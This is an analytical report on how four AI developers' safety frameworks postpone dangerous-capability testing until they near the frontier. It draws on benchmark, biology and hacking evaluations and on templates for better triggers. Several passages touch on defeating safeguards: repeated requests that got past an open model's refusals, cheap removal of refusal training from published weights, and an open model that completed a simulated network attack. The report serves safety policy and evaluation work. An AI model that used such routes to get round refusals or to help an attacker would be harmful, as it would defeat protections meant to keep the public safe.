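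This is an exception to the rule that a moving trigger never fires for a developer that stays behind, but it depends on the company continuing to use an old test. If the company switches to a harder benchmark whenever the leaders approach 100%, the gap reopens and the trigger may never fire. A company might well switch for good scientific reasons.

### Amending the framework first

A company can most easily escape any form of trigger by changing its framework before the trigger fires. If its models improve by 14 points a year, raising a fixed trigger score by seven points postpones the duty to test by six months, and raising it by 14 points every year postpones the duty forever. The company would not have broken its framework, because the old clause never took effect.

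How easily a company can change its trigger depends on its rules for amendments. Magic's rules are the strictest of the four, requiring board approval and outside advice, but they would still let it replace LiveCodeBench with a harder test on which its models score well below 50%.

At G42, according to METR, the Frontier AI Governance Board proposes changes and the Executive Leadership Committee approves them, so executives control both steps. G42 could weaken the presumption's standard from "definitively below the capability threshold" to "safe enough to release" without consulting anyone outside the company. Naver's 2024 framework promised continuous updates to keep up with "changing environments" but set no conditions for them, and the 2026 framework that replaced it dropped the frontier tier. Cohere's framework had no trigger, but Cohere also described it as a first version that it would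 update.

Publishing changes in advance makes this escape easier to see. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect and to list the differences in a change log. Microsoft promised only to publish updates at the time of adoption "where appropriate". With a rule like Anthropic's, outsiders could compare the date of an amendment with the company's next model release and ask whether the new model would have met the old condition.

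## What the four companies have done since publishing

The four companies have had between 22 and 30 months to act on their frameworks, but outsiders can check only part of what they did. Epoch AI's capabilities index, the most convenient measure of distance from the frontier, includes none of their models. The companies also seldom publish the scores their clauses depend on. The lack of a published result does not prove that a company skipped the test.

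### Magic: a stronger model and no public score

LLM Reference, a catalogue of language models updated on 1 December 2026, dates Magic's latest release to 29 August 2024. That release was LTM-2-mini, and its selling point was memory. According to The Decoder's *LTM-2-mini sets new record for AI context processing*, it can take in 100 million tokens at once, or about ten million lines of code. Magic introduced its own benchmark, HashHop, to measure how well models handle such long inputs. A good HashHop result is little evidence that a model can solve contest problems, and even less that it could help with an attack.

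If Magic has released nothing to the public since then, its promise to test models before public deployment has not yet applied to any model. But under the 50% clause, a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench also limits what Magic may do with unreleased models.

Magic has kept training models. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic's research update of 8 September, reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about one fiftieth of the computation, for about $500,000. Magic then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and "meaningfully outperformed" every publicly available base model on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

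Training with ten times the computation almost certainly counts as "substantial further model development", the phrase in Magic's policy. If the smaller model had scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, Magic was therefore supposed to add the promised evaluations to its policy before training the larger one.

There appears to be no public LiveCodeBench score for any Magic model, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. The smaller model may well have scored below 50%, since base models usually do much worse on contest problems than they do after further training. Perplexity cannot be converted into a LiveCodeBench score. But a finished model built on either of Magic's base models would very probably score above 50%, because Qwen3-14B, a far smaller model than DeepSeek's, scores above 60%. Magic is therefore either past its fixed trigger or likely to pass it as soon as it turns this work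 into a coding product.

The Vals AI leaderboard has been archived, so someone else would have to test any new Magic model, or Magic would have to publish its own figure.

Magic's policy still lacked the promised evaluations when SaferAI graded it, in an assessment that closed before February 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Magic's statement that an internal team "will develop and execute" them. Only two of the twelve companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the assessment. It is unclear whether Magic has since added the evaluations.

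Its moving trigger has probably not been met. A model can beat every open base model without exceeding the frontier of coding performance, because the best coding models are closed and their makers don't release the base versions for comparison.

Magic's update also suggests that computation can be a poor measure of how close a developer is to the frontier. Magic says its smaller model used about half as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. The larger model used about five times as much as GPT-3 but a fifth as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, which it outperformed. Suppose a policy required testing once a developer had used a tenth of the computation behind the largest known model. Magic's smaller model, at 2% of DeepSeek's figure, would have been far below that threshold, although it predicted text as well as one of the best open models.

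Such a gain also undermines the assumption that a follower's lag behind the frontier stays constant. Magic estimates that a model as capable as its larger one would otherwise have cost more than $100 million to train. A company that can train one for $4 million may catch up much faster than its budget would suggest, which would leave its safety staff less time to prepare.

### G42: more governance, no published results

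G42's company Inception developed the Jais models, which specialise in Arabic, with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the American chip company Cerebras. In September 2025, G42 and the university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they made by further training one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

These arrangements make it harder to say which models the framework covers. A G42 company clearly has to apply it to a model it builds alone. If a university further trains a Chinese base model and G42 helps release the result, each partner could assume another has done the biology tests. G42 uses a checklist of more than forty questions to vet AI systems it buys from outside vendors. The topics G42 names include legal compliance, training data, privacy and bias, but not dangerous capabilities.

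Distance from the frontier matters less for G42 than for Magic, because G42 promised to run preliminary biology and hacking benchmarks from the outset. Some results should exist for its models, however far behind they are. Stelling and colleagues also quote a commitment by G42 to produce internal reports with detailed results of capability evaluations at least every six months, and to share them with its governance board and Executive Leadership Committee. Counting from February 2025, three reports would have been due by August 2026.

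They are internal, so G42 has not broken its commitment by keeping them private. But the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of October 2025 came out two months after the first one was due and contains no dangerous-capability results. G42 does not name any model that it has given preliminary tests or for which it has used the cleared-model presumption. A reader cannot tell whether G42 had run the tests or, if it had, what the results were.

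Most of the testing G42 describes covers things other than dangerous capabilities. The company requires automated and manual red-teaming. Its health company, M42, built the MEDIC leaderboard, which rates medical language models on clinical safety, ethics and reasoning. AraGen, a leaderboard for Arabic text, scores answers on six qualities, from correctness to harmlessness. G42 has also written criteria for AI used in energy systems. These measures are useful to people who will rely on the models, but a model could do well on all of them and still be able to help someone make a pathogen, because a harmless answer to an ordinary question doesn't show what else the model can do.

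G42 comes closest to discussing the subject of its framework when it mentions new benchmarks for misinformation and "security-related prompts", which it describes as still developing. The report's account of G42's evaluation work omits the X-Risks Leaderboard, which is the closest any of the four companies has come to public hazard testing.

The report only partly shows whether G42 kept to its phased plan. By October 2025, two months after the first phase was due to end, G42 had a frontier committee with written responsibilities. It had also drawn up terms of reference for a new top body, the RAI Executive Council, which it described as "ready to actively engage". That wording suggests the council had not yet done much. G42 had added autonomous decision-making to its list of capability thresholds, which already covered biology and hacking. It did not say what level of autonomy would count,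 so it is unclear whether it had finished a definition or only named a topic.

At the time of the report, G42 was halfway through the second phase. It was still putting continuous monitoring and incident-reporting procedures in place, and had recently created a Model Repository that records every model from the design stage onward, with all risk assessments and tests. The repository could be the most valuable item for checking the presumption, because if staff enter the comparison model and the scores there, an auditor can check the reasoning later without relying on anyone's memory. The first annual external audit would have been due by about February 2026.

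G42 sends frontier models to the committee for an assessment before development begins, and a project that the committee considers too risky does not go ahead. This review can stop a bad idea before much work goes into it, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. The examples G42 gives for this stage are bias, fairness and privacy. A second review, before deployment, includes red-teaming and tests in varied scenarios. A biology evaluation would naturally belong in this second review, but G42 does not mention one there.

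### Naver: a new framework without the old condition

Naver changed the most. If its 2024 framework had applied to HyperCLOVA X as a frontier system, Naver would have had to evaluate the model every three months, or at least seven times between August 2024, when it called the model frontier, and July 2026. It also released new versions in that period, including a reasoning model, HyperCLOVA X Think, in mid-2025. Naver then published a new framework under which it no longer matters whether HyperCLOVA X counts as a frontier system.

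Naver (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, the company is building AI into its search, shopping and other services, and the same model can pose different risks in different services. Second, its products now often combine several models, some made by other companies, whereas in 2024 a single large model typically handled every request. Third, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

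The second reason is the strongest. Under the 2024 framework, Naver sorted AI systems by how advanced they were, which is little help in assessing a product that sends some requests to Naver's own model and others to a competitor's. A review of the whole service can cover both models and find faults that arise only when models work together, such as when one model's mistaken output becomes another's instruction.

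Naver's new framework aims to protect users, other members of society, and the businesses and others that make up the "AI service ecosystem". It combines these three groups with three things to protect: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Staff use the resulting nine categories to decide which risks to look for in a service, and a second grid to choose precautions. If a service is in an area that the AI Basic Act treats as high-impact and its expected impact is high, Naver assesses it before launch and continues to evaluate it afterwards. For narrow, low-impact services, Naver takes suitable safety measures and then corrects problems as they appear.

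| | 2024 beta | ASF 2.0 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver reviews | AI systems | AI services, including those that use outside models |
| Loss of control | Evaluation every three months for frontier systems | No such category |
| Effect of a jump in performance | Earlier evaluation after a sixfold increase | None stated |
| Misuse | Rules based on purpose and need for guardrails | Folded into the nine categories of harm |
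| Strictest response | No release of special-purpose systems with a high need for guardrails | Assessment before launch, then continuing evaluation |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board or its risk management committee |

None of the three reasons explains why loss of control disappeared. A company can review its services and still examine its strongest model every quarter. Naver argues that checking the model alone is no longer enough, which is, if anything, a reason to do more. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*, a report for the Korean outlet Edaily, similarly says that Naver went from a single standard centred on performance to one that includes context, use and impact. The word "includes" suggests that performance still counts, but no rule in the published framework depends on it.

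Naver's misuse rules also became weaker. Naver writes that it based the new categories on the misuse risks in the beta. The beta prohibited the release of special-purpose systems with a high need for guardrails, but the new grid contains no such prohibition. Naver now runs a safety evaluation to decide whether a service meets its standards, which implies that a service could fail, but it has not published the standards. The evaluation checks whether the service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. It does not call for measuring what a determined attacker could do with the underlying model.

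For example, Naver would probably classify a general-purpose assistant with a good knowledge of biochemistry as a general service with broad use and set safety measures before launch. Those measures might be excellent, but staff would have to choose them without a test result showing whether the model could only repeat a textbook or could also guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. These abilities call for quite different safeguards. A service review would also miss a model that Naver had trained but not yet put into a product, or one whose weights it had published for others to use.

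Naver notes that AI agents increasingly reason and act on their own within limits that users set, and it promises to examine risks that "need to be newly defined". One would expect loss of control to come up again with such agents, but this time Naver sets no schedule or condition for examining the risks.

Naver never states that it has withdrawn the beta, so it is unclear whether the company still evaluates frontier systems every three months. Lee calls ASF 2.0 an updated version of the beta, which suggests replacement. Lee also reports that Naver "expanded" the scope from models to services, which could mean that the old duties continue alongside the new ones. Replacement seems more likely, since the new document covers the same ground, from definitions to governance, and doesn't refer readers back to the beta.

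According to Lee, Naver applied its new review process to AI Tab from design to launch. It unveiled the service in June 2026. Naver also set up its AI Safety Center in March 2026 and plans regular progress reports, which could include evaluation results.

Naver has at least published its reasons for changing its approach, as the Seoul commitments require of signatories. Outsiders can therefore see which change those reasons don't cover.

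### Cohere: nothing to trigger

Cohere released Command A in March 2025, a month after publishing its framework, and Command A Reasoning that August. The framework has no frontier-proximity trigger, so neither release could be checked against one. Cohere was not among the companies that revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading.

The rule against significant regressions applies to both models. Reasoning tends to make a model better at mathematics, programming and planning, and the rule gives Cohere no reason to stop an improvement, even one that would also help an attacker. To show that nothing had got worse, Cohere would need to publish results for consecutive models on the same safety tests under the same settings. Showing that dangerous capabilities had not improved would take tests that the framework does not require.

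Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 0% for its commitments on evaluating capabilities, the lowest score of the twelve companies. They gave it 50% for looking for new risks after deployment, one of the two highest scores on that criterion, because Cohere promises continuous monitoring, though mostly for security weaknesses. These scores are consistent with Cohere expecting to learn about dangers from customers' use of its models, but it can't see that use when customers run the models themselves.

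### How the four frameworks were graded

SaferAI's study is the most detailed outside assessment of these documents. Its 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion has a checklist, and a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more reviewed it for consistency. The researchers used their own judgement to set the weights within each area. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

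| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver (2024 beta) | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

G42 came third of the twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, while Magic, Naver and Cohere took the last three places. The researchers disclose that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework. They took their criteria from an earlier paper by Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote this study. A framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally fit SaferAI's idea of a good one. The score may still be right, since the researchers publish a quotation and a reason for every grade, but G42's lead over the other three is weaker evidence than it looks.

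The study has no criterion for frontier-proximity triggers, and this affects some of the grades. Naver received 90% for how often it promised to evaluate its models, second only to Anthropic, because the beta contained both a time limit and a performance limit. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a schedule existed but not which systems it covered. On a strict reading of Naver's tiers, the schedule may have covered none.

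The researchers treat Magic similarly. They count its numerical indicators and its promise of quarterly evaluations as strengths, and they single out its use of outside advisers when it develops tests or changes benchmarks. A number is easier to check than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", which most companies use. But the quarterly tests cover programming, and a number helps outsiders only if they can see the score. Magic got 0% for sharing information with other companies and governments.

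G42's high grades are mainly for governance, including 90% each for its management risk committee and external audits. These were promises when the researchers read them. Although G42 also promised elicitation, the researchers found that it had not justified its assumption that its evaluation methods would match a real attacker's efforts. Naver's best governance grade, 90%, is for its board's role in risk decisions, which the new framework keeps.

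On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading the field. They suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies, or that companies behind the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they write, "making ambitious documentation easier to publish". The second explanation applies especially to clauses that postpone testing until a company nears the frontier. A company that expects to stay behind can promise demanding tests that it will probably never have to run, and a grader who reads only the promise will give it the same credit as a company that has to run them soon.

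## Whether distance from the frontier is a good reason to postpone testing

A clause that never takes effect does no harm if the tests it postpones would have been wasted on a weak model. There is a serious case that testing weak models is wasteful, starting with the cost of the tests.

### What a serious evaluation costs

OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, using a "helpful-only" version of the model trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse. It gave the model 350 unpublished questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and 108 on faulty laboratory protocols. For comparison, 19 scientists with PhDs answered the protocol questions. Outside specialists tested whether the model could help design new threats. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran their own tests, and two of its virologists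 spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. Seven more experts spent three to five hours each with it. After these tests, OpenAI still had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A start-up could reasonably doubt that it would learn much from a cheaper copy of this programme. Cohere's doubts about research on catastrophic risk support this view. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on models with downloadable weights, also describes the methods as immature and often opaque.

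But only part of the work is expensive. The same paper distinguishes automated tests from sessions with experts and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. A company can run the automated tests at scale with little supervision. For example, LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions written by virologists. The computing is cheap too. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at its simulated attack on a company network at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so ten attempts with either model would cost less than $500. Building the simulated network takes experts, however, and few followers could do it themselves.

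OpenAI's sessions with the seven experts took only 21 to 35 hours in total, about one person's working week. A company with no biosecurity staff would probably find it harder to choose the right experts and prepare useful tasks for them.

Cost is therefore a good reason to postpone an uplift trial but a poor reason to postpone a benchmark. G42 makes roughly this distinction, while Magic's 50% clause postpones both. OpenAI's inconclusive result was still useful, because the company responded by turning on stronger safeguards.

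### How much warning the leaders give

A follower can also argue that richer companies will find any new danger first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this is likely. In their model, a system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing for training and how much performance each dollar buys. Each dollar buys more as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

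As efficiency rises, more developers can afford any given level of performance, and the biggest spenders can go further with the same money. If a dangerous ability appears at some level, the biggest spenders reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies improve their security. If the leaders test well and publish what they find, a follower's own tests might seem redundant.

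The main objection to postponing tests follows from the same model, because each developer in turn reaches the dangerous level. Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Frontier targets suit someone who wants to know how fast the world is approaching AGI, which can be tracked by watching the largest systems. Toner puts biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group, where the concern is a particular level of ability that quickly becomes cheaper and more widely available. A testing trigger that moves with the frontier is suited only to the first group.

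Toner limits this argument to misuse by people, so it does not directly apply to Naver's 2024 frontier tier, which concerned only loss of control. But a model able to escape its developer's control could presumably do so whether or not a rival had built a better one.

We can now roughly measure how much warning the leaders gave about biology. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced its first use of stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need them, but had not yet determined whether Opus 4 did. The company wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg).

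OpenAI took the same step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which Fortune (2025) reported was its first product classified as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI explained that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model over it. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way. These dates mark when two leading companies could no longer rule out the danger, though neither had shown that its model was dangerous.

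About eight months later, anyone could download a model about as capable overall as GPT-5. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks used problems that were not public, and CAISI had committed to all nine before seeing any results. It gave DeepSeek's model 800 points on its combined scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high. DeepSeek's model was therefore far behind the frontier, but it was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had thought needed stronger biological safeguards.

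The next leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. How far it trailed the leading models depended heavily on the subject, as these scores from CAISI's tests show.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
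| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science) | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench (building working attacks) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 earned 90% of Mythos Preview's score on FrontierScience but only 37% on ExploitBench, which tests hacking. The gap between the models is smaller in science partly because the science tests are easier. Even so, a company that measured its distance from the frontier on hacking could badly misjudge its distance in biology.

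None of these benchmarks measures how much a model could help someone make a weapon, so models that match in general ability may not match in dangerous biology. There is less direct evidence on that. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a SaferAI evaluation that placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. Both came out well after the first models with stronger biological safeguards, so GLM-5.2 has probably passed the level of capability at which Anthropic and OpenAI added those safeguards.

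Comparisons with human experts don't settle the matter either. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI released o3 before ChatGPT agent and did not classify it as High, so the company evidently did not think beating experts on a written test was enough to cross the threshold. SecureBio's public dashboard of biology scores shows that the leading models have since improved on such tests.

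Large Chinese developers built these open-weight models, and there is no comparable evidence about Naver, Cohere or G42. The closest is Magic's report that its base model predicts text better than DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model. If Magic's finished model kept that advantage, it could be about as capable overall as GPT-5. That would be a good reason to run a biology benchmark, even though a model trained mostly on code might know little biology.

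A follower must also work out when a leader's warning will apply to its own models, and estimates of the lag vary widely. DeepSeek's published benchmark results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leaders, whereas CAISI's tests suggested about eight. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as estimating three to six months. A company that scheduled its biology tests for eight months after a leader's announcement would be six months late if its models were only two months behind.

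A follower would also need time to build safeguards. Anthropic applied its protections early so that it could develop and refine them before it needed them. A follower that starts only when its model becomes dangerous loses that time. Of the four frameworks' clauses, only G42's clearly provides for a response to another company's warning.

Leading developers can also miss dangerous abilities. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some may come to light only after a model is widely available. Toner allows that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. A company that had never tested its older models would not know which of them to worry about.

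### Far behind, but able to attack a network

The clearest example of a low-ranking model that can do something dangerous comes from hacking. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the leading models. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the most capable models achieved the most serious kind of attack 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

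However, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, and one success in ten gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. If the rate were 10%, ten attempts would include at least one success about 65% of the time. A moving-frontier trigger based on average scores would have placed Kimi K3 safely behind the frontier, but its average of 17 steps understates the danger because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

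Rank does matter in one respect, because defenders with a better model may be able to find and repair flaws before attackers with a weaker one can exploit them. For this reason, AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, and Toner accepts that such a defence can work to some extent in some cases. It works less well in biology, where, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker one. Distance from the frontier is therefore a better reason to postpone hacking tests than biology tests, provided that defenders use the time.

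### What a weaker model adds

The last argument for postponement is that an attacker will choose the best model available, so a weaker one adds almost no risk. Meta made a careful version of this argument for Code World Model, a programming model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of biological knowledge and experimental design in which the model performed at or below the level of Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, three comparable open models. Anyone can download those three, so Code World Model probably gave an attacker little new help.

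Meta reached this conclusion by testing Code World Model, whereas a company that relies on a postponement clause assumes the result without testing. Meta's comparison shows only how much the model adds to what is already available. If the other three models in the comparison were dangerous, Code World Model could be dangerous too.

The argument is much weaker when the stronger model is closed. Someone who asks Claude Opus 4 for help with a weapon has to get past classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. Anthropic also monitors for attempts to get around these classifiers and pays outsiders who find ways to do it. To keep thieves from taking the weights and running the model without these protections, it uses more than 100 security measures, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The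 LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied for the first time on its safeguards, and not just on a lack of dangerous ability, to argue that a system was safe.

The existence of stronger models with safeguards doesn't show that a model from a developer behind the frontier adds little risk, because that model may lack such safeguards. The most capable model that will actually help an attacker could therefore be the weaker one.

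Refusal tests suggest that the difference is large. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on dangerous biology questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the top of that range. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. It also refused none of ten tasks to build software attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish running its hacking benchmark on it.

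Publishing the weights makes the problem permanent. The developer can no longer monitor or ban users, and people with the weights can often undo refusal training cheaply. AISI didn't even need to do that with DeepSeek V4 Pro, because repeating a request a few times got past the model's occasional refusals. The same problem applies to any model whose weights G42 publishes, and to a lesser extent to the Cohere models that customers run themselves.

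A better version of the argument compares a new model with the best open-weight models instead of the frontier. Nobody can recall GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a new model that is weaker than both at biology and hacking would seem to add little risk, even without safeguards. But a developer can make this comparison only by running hazard tests on its own model. The argument may therefore justify lighter safeguards if the results come out as expected, but it can't justify skipping the tests.

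### Models that general scores miss

All three arguments depend on the assumption that danger rises with general ability and therefore appears first in the largest models. Pilz and colleagues expect this to be true in most cases, but they note an exception for models trained on specialised data. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3, and similar tools could matter a great deal for biological weapons.

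Such models can't take a programming test, so neither of Magic's triggers would apply to them. A rule based on computing power would also miss them. According to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), specialised biology models are smaller than leading language models and usually have public weights, which makes them easy to modify and hard to safeguard. The institute tested removing dangerous material from the training data as a possible safeguard for protein models. It worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training could undo it.

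A small company is as likely as a large one to build a model of this kind, so it may not be able to count on a warning from frontier developers. G42 appears to have recognised the problem. In a passage that METR quotes, G42 says it is "critical" to develop measures for biological design tools over time, but notes that there is less research to build on. METR's template for followers already covers such models because one of its conditions concerns chemical and biological training data.

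### Which triggers survive

Given these objections, a moving frontier is not a sound trigger for biological-misuse testing, because a model can reach the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI became cautious while still ranking low among current models. The trigger is partly justified for hacking tests because defenders have a head start.

Fixed-score triggers work better, but Magic's 50% threshold could still miss a model that specialises in biology. A fixed score on a biology benchmark would solve this problem for language models, though a protein model would need a different test.

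G42's cleared-model presumption also still holds, but it requires a comparison model that is definitively below the threshold, and since mid-2025 this requirement has excluded some of the most obvious candidates. Neither Claude Opus 4 nor GPT-5 can be the comparison model for biology based on its developer's original assessment, so a G42 model about as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro would need a clearance from another source or its own in-depth evaluation.

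## How to write a trigger that cannot be postponed indefinitely

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

Under METR's template for companies behind the frontier, the lighter rules apply only while a model scores below set thresholds on general and hazard benchmarks and has not been specially trained on chemical or biological data. Otherwise the full measures, including dangerous-capability evaluations, take effect. Both sets of thresholds are based on the frontier models of early 2024.

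METR gives early 2024 only as an example date and leaves the scores blank, so a company could still fill in high ones. If the company followed the example honestly, almost any sizeable language model built in late 2026 would exceed at least one threshold. A company that adopted the template now would in effect be promising to run full evaluations straight away, except on small or weak models.

A model has to score below the threshold on every benchmark the company lists, which makes a borderline result harder to exploit. The model in the earlier example, which would solve 52% of programming problems in the long run, had a 31% chance of scoring 50% or less on any one of three sets. If the company has to use all three sets instead of picking one, the chance that the model stays at or below 50% falls from about 67% to 3% (0.31³). The drawback is false alarms, since a model that would solve 48%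 in the long run would exceed 50% on at least one set about 60% of the time.

The template also requires the company to work out how its scores rise with training compute and forecast how much more compute it would need to cross each threshold. Suppose its last two models scored 8% and 13% on BioLP-Bench, a test of laboratory protocols, and the second used four times as much compute. If each further fourfold increase also added five points, the company would reach a threshold of 20% after about a sevenfold increase. A forecast based on two results is rough, but it would give the company reason not to start a run ten times as large without biology tests ready.

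The chief executive and staff receive these forecasts periodically. An outside auditor receives the scores and forecasts every three to six months, and the company publishes the scores whenever it releases a model. When a model reaches a threshold, the responsible team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company that the full measures now apply.

The company then evaluates that model for dangerous capabilities, and does so again after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. An internal committee and an outside organisation decide which dangers the results rule out. Before scaling up a leading model, the company must write a safety case, which is an argument that the next run will not cross a danger level the company has not prepared for. A third party must approve the safety case. Magic would have needed one before its tenfold scale-up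 in 2026.

Two gaps remain. The company publishes benchmark scores only with a release, so outsiders would not see the scores of a model it keeps in-house. An internal committee must review any change to the thresholds at least two weeks before adoption, but the public sees the change only when it takes effect. The company could therefore raise a threshold just before its next model reached it. Because the auditor has seen the forecasts, it would probably notice, but it has no power to stop the change.

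### Screening tests and safe comparison models

Microsoft also begins with tests that take little effort to run. It looks for "leading indicators", which are high scores on benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning, that it expects to develop before or alongside the dangerous ones. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply. The company's framework, as quoted by METR, rates each danger as low, medium, high or critical. In biology, for instance, a model is a medium risk if it gives an existing expert some help with a known threat, and a high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education.

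Microsoft's screening at least every six months is a useful backstop because it retests models even if nobody has retrained them. But a developer behind the frontier that copied Microsoft's whole process would keep repeating the screening and might never run the deeper test, because its models would never show frontier capabilities. General benchmarks could also miss a model that is unusually good at biology. METR's template avoids both problems by using fixed scores and separate hazard tests.

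The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a provision for "similarly safe or safer" models that resembles G42's cleared-model presumption but requires different evidence. It sets out the requirements in two stages.

The company first needs a safe reference model. The model must have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes a company knows enough about its own models, and about any others for which it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

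The company then compares its new model with the reference model, one risk at a time. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must not score higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model more dangerous. If the company lacks information or its measurements are uncertain, it must allow a wide safety margin.

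*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an example of how a company might use the provision. The speaker imagines a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it does not have to prove everything again for Sonnet.

G42 could hardly use a rival's closed model in this way, because it would not have the weights or know enough about the safeguards. It would need its own model or a well-documented open-weight one. But G42's presumption is stricter in another way, because a reference model under the European code may be dangerous in itself and acceptable only because of its safeguards. The code partly makes up for this by requiring a comparison of safeguards too, so a follower could not cite a well-protected model and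 then release an equally capable one without protection.

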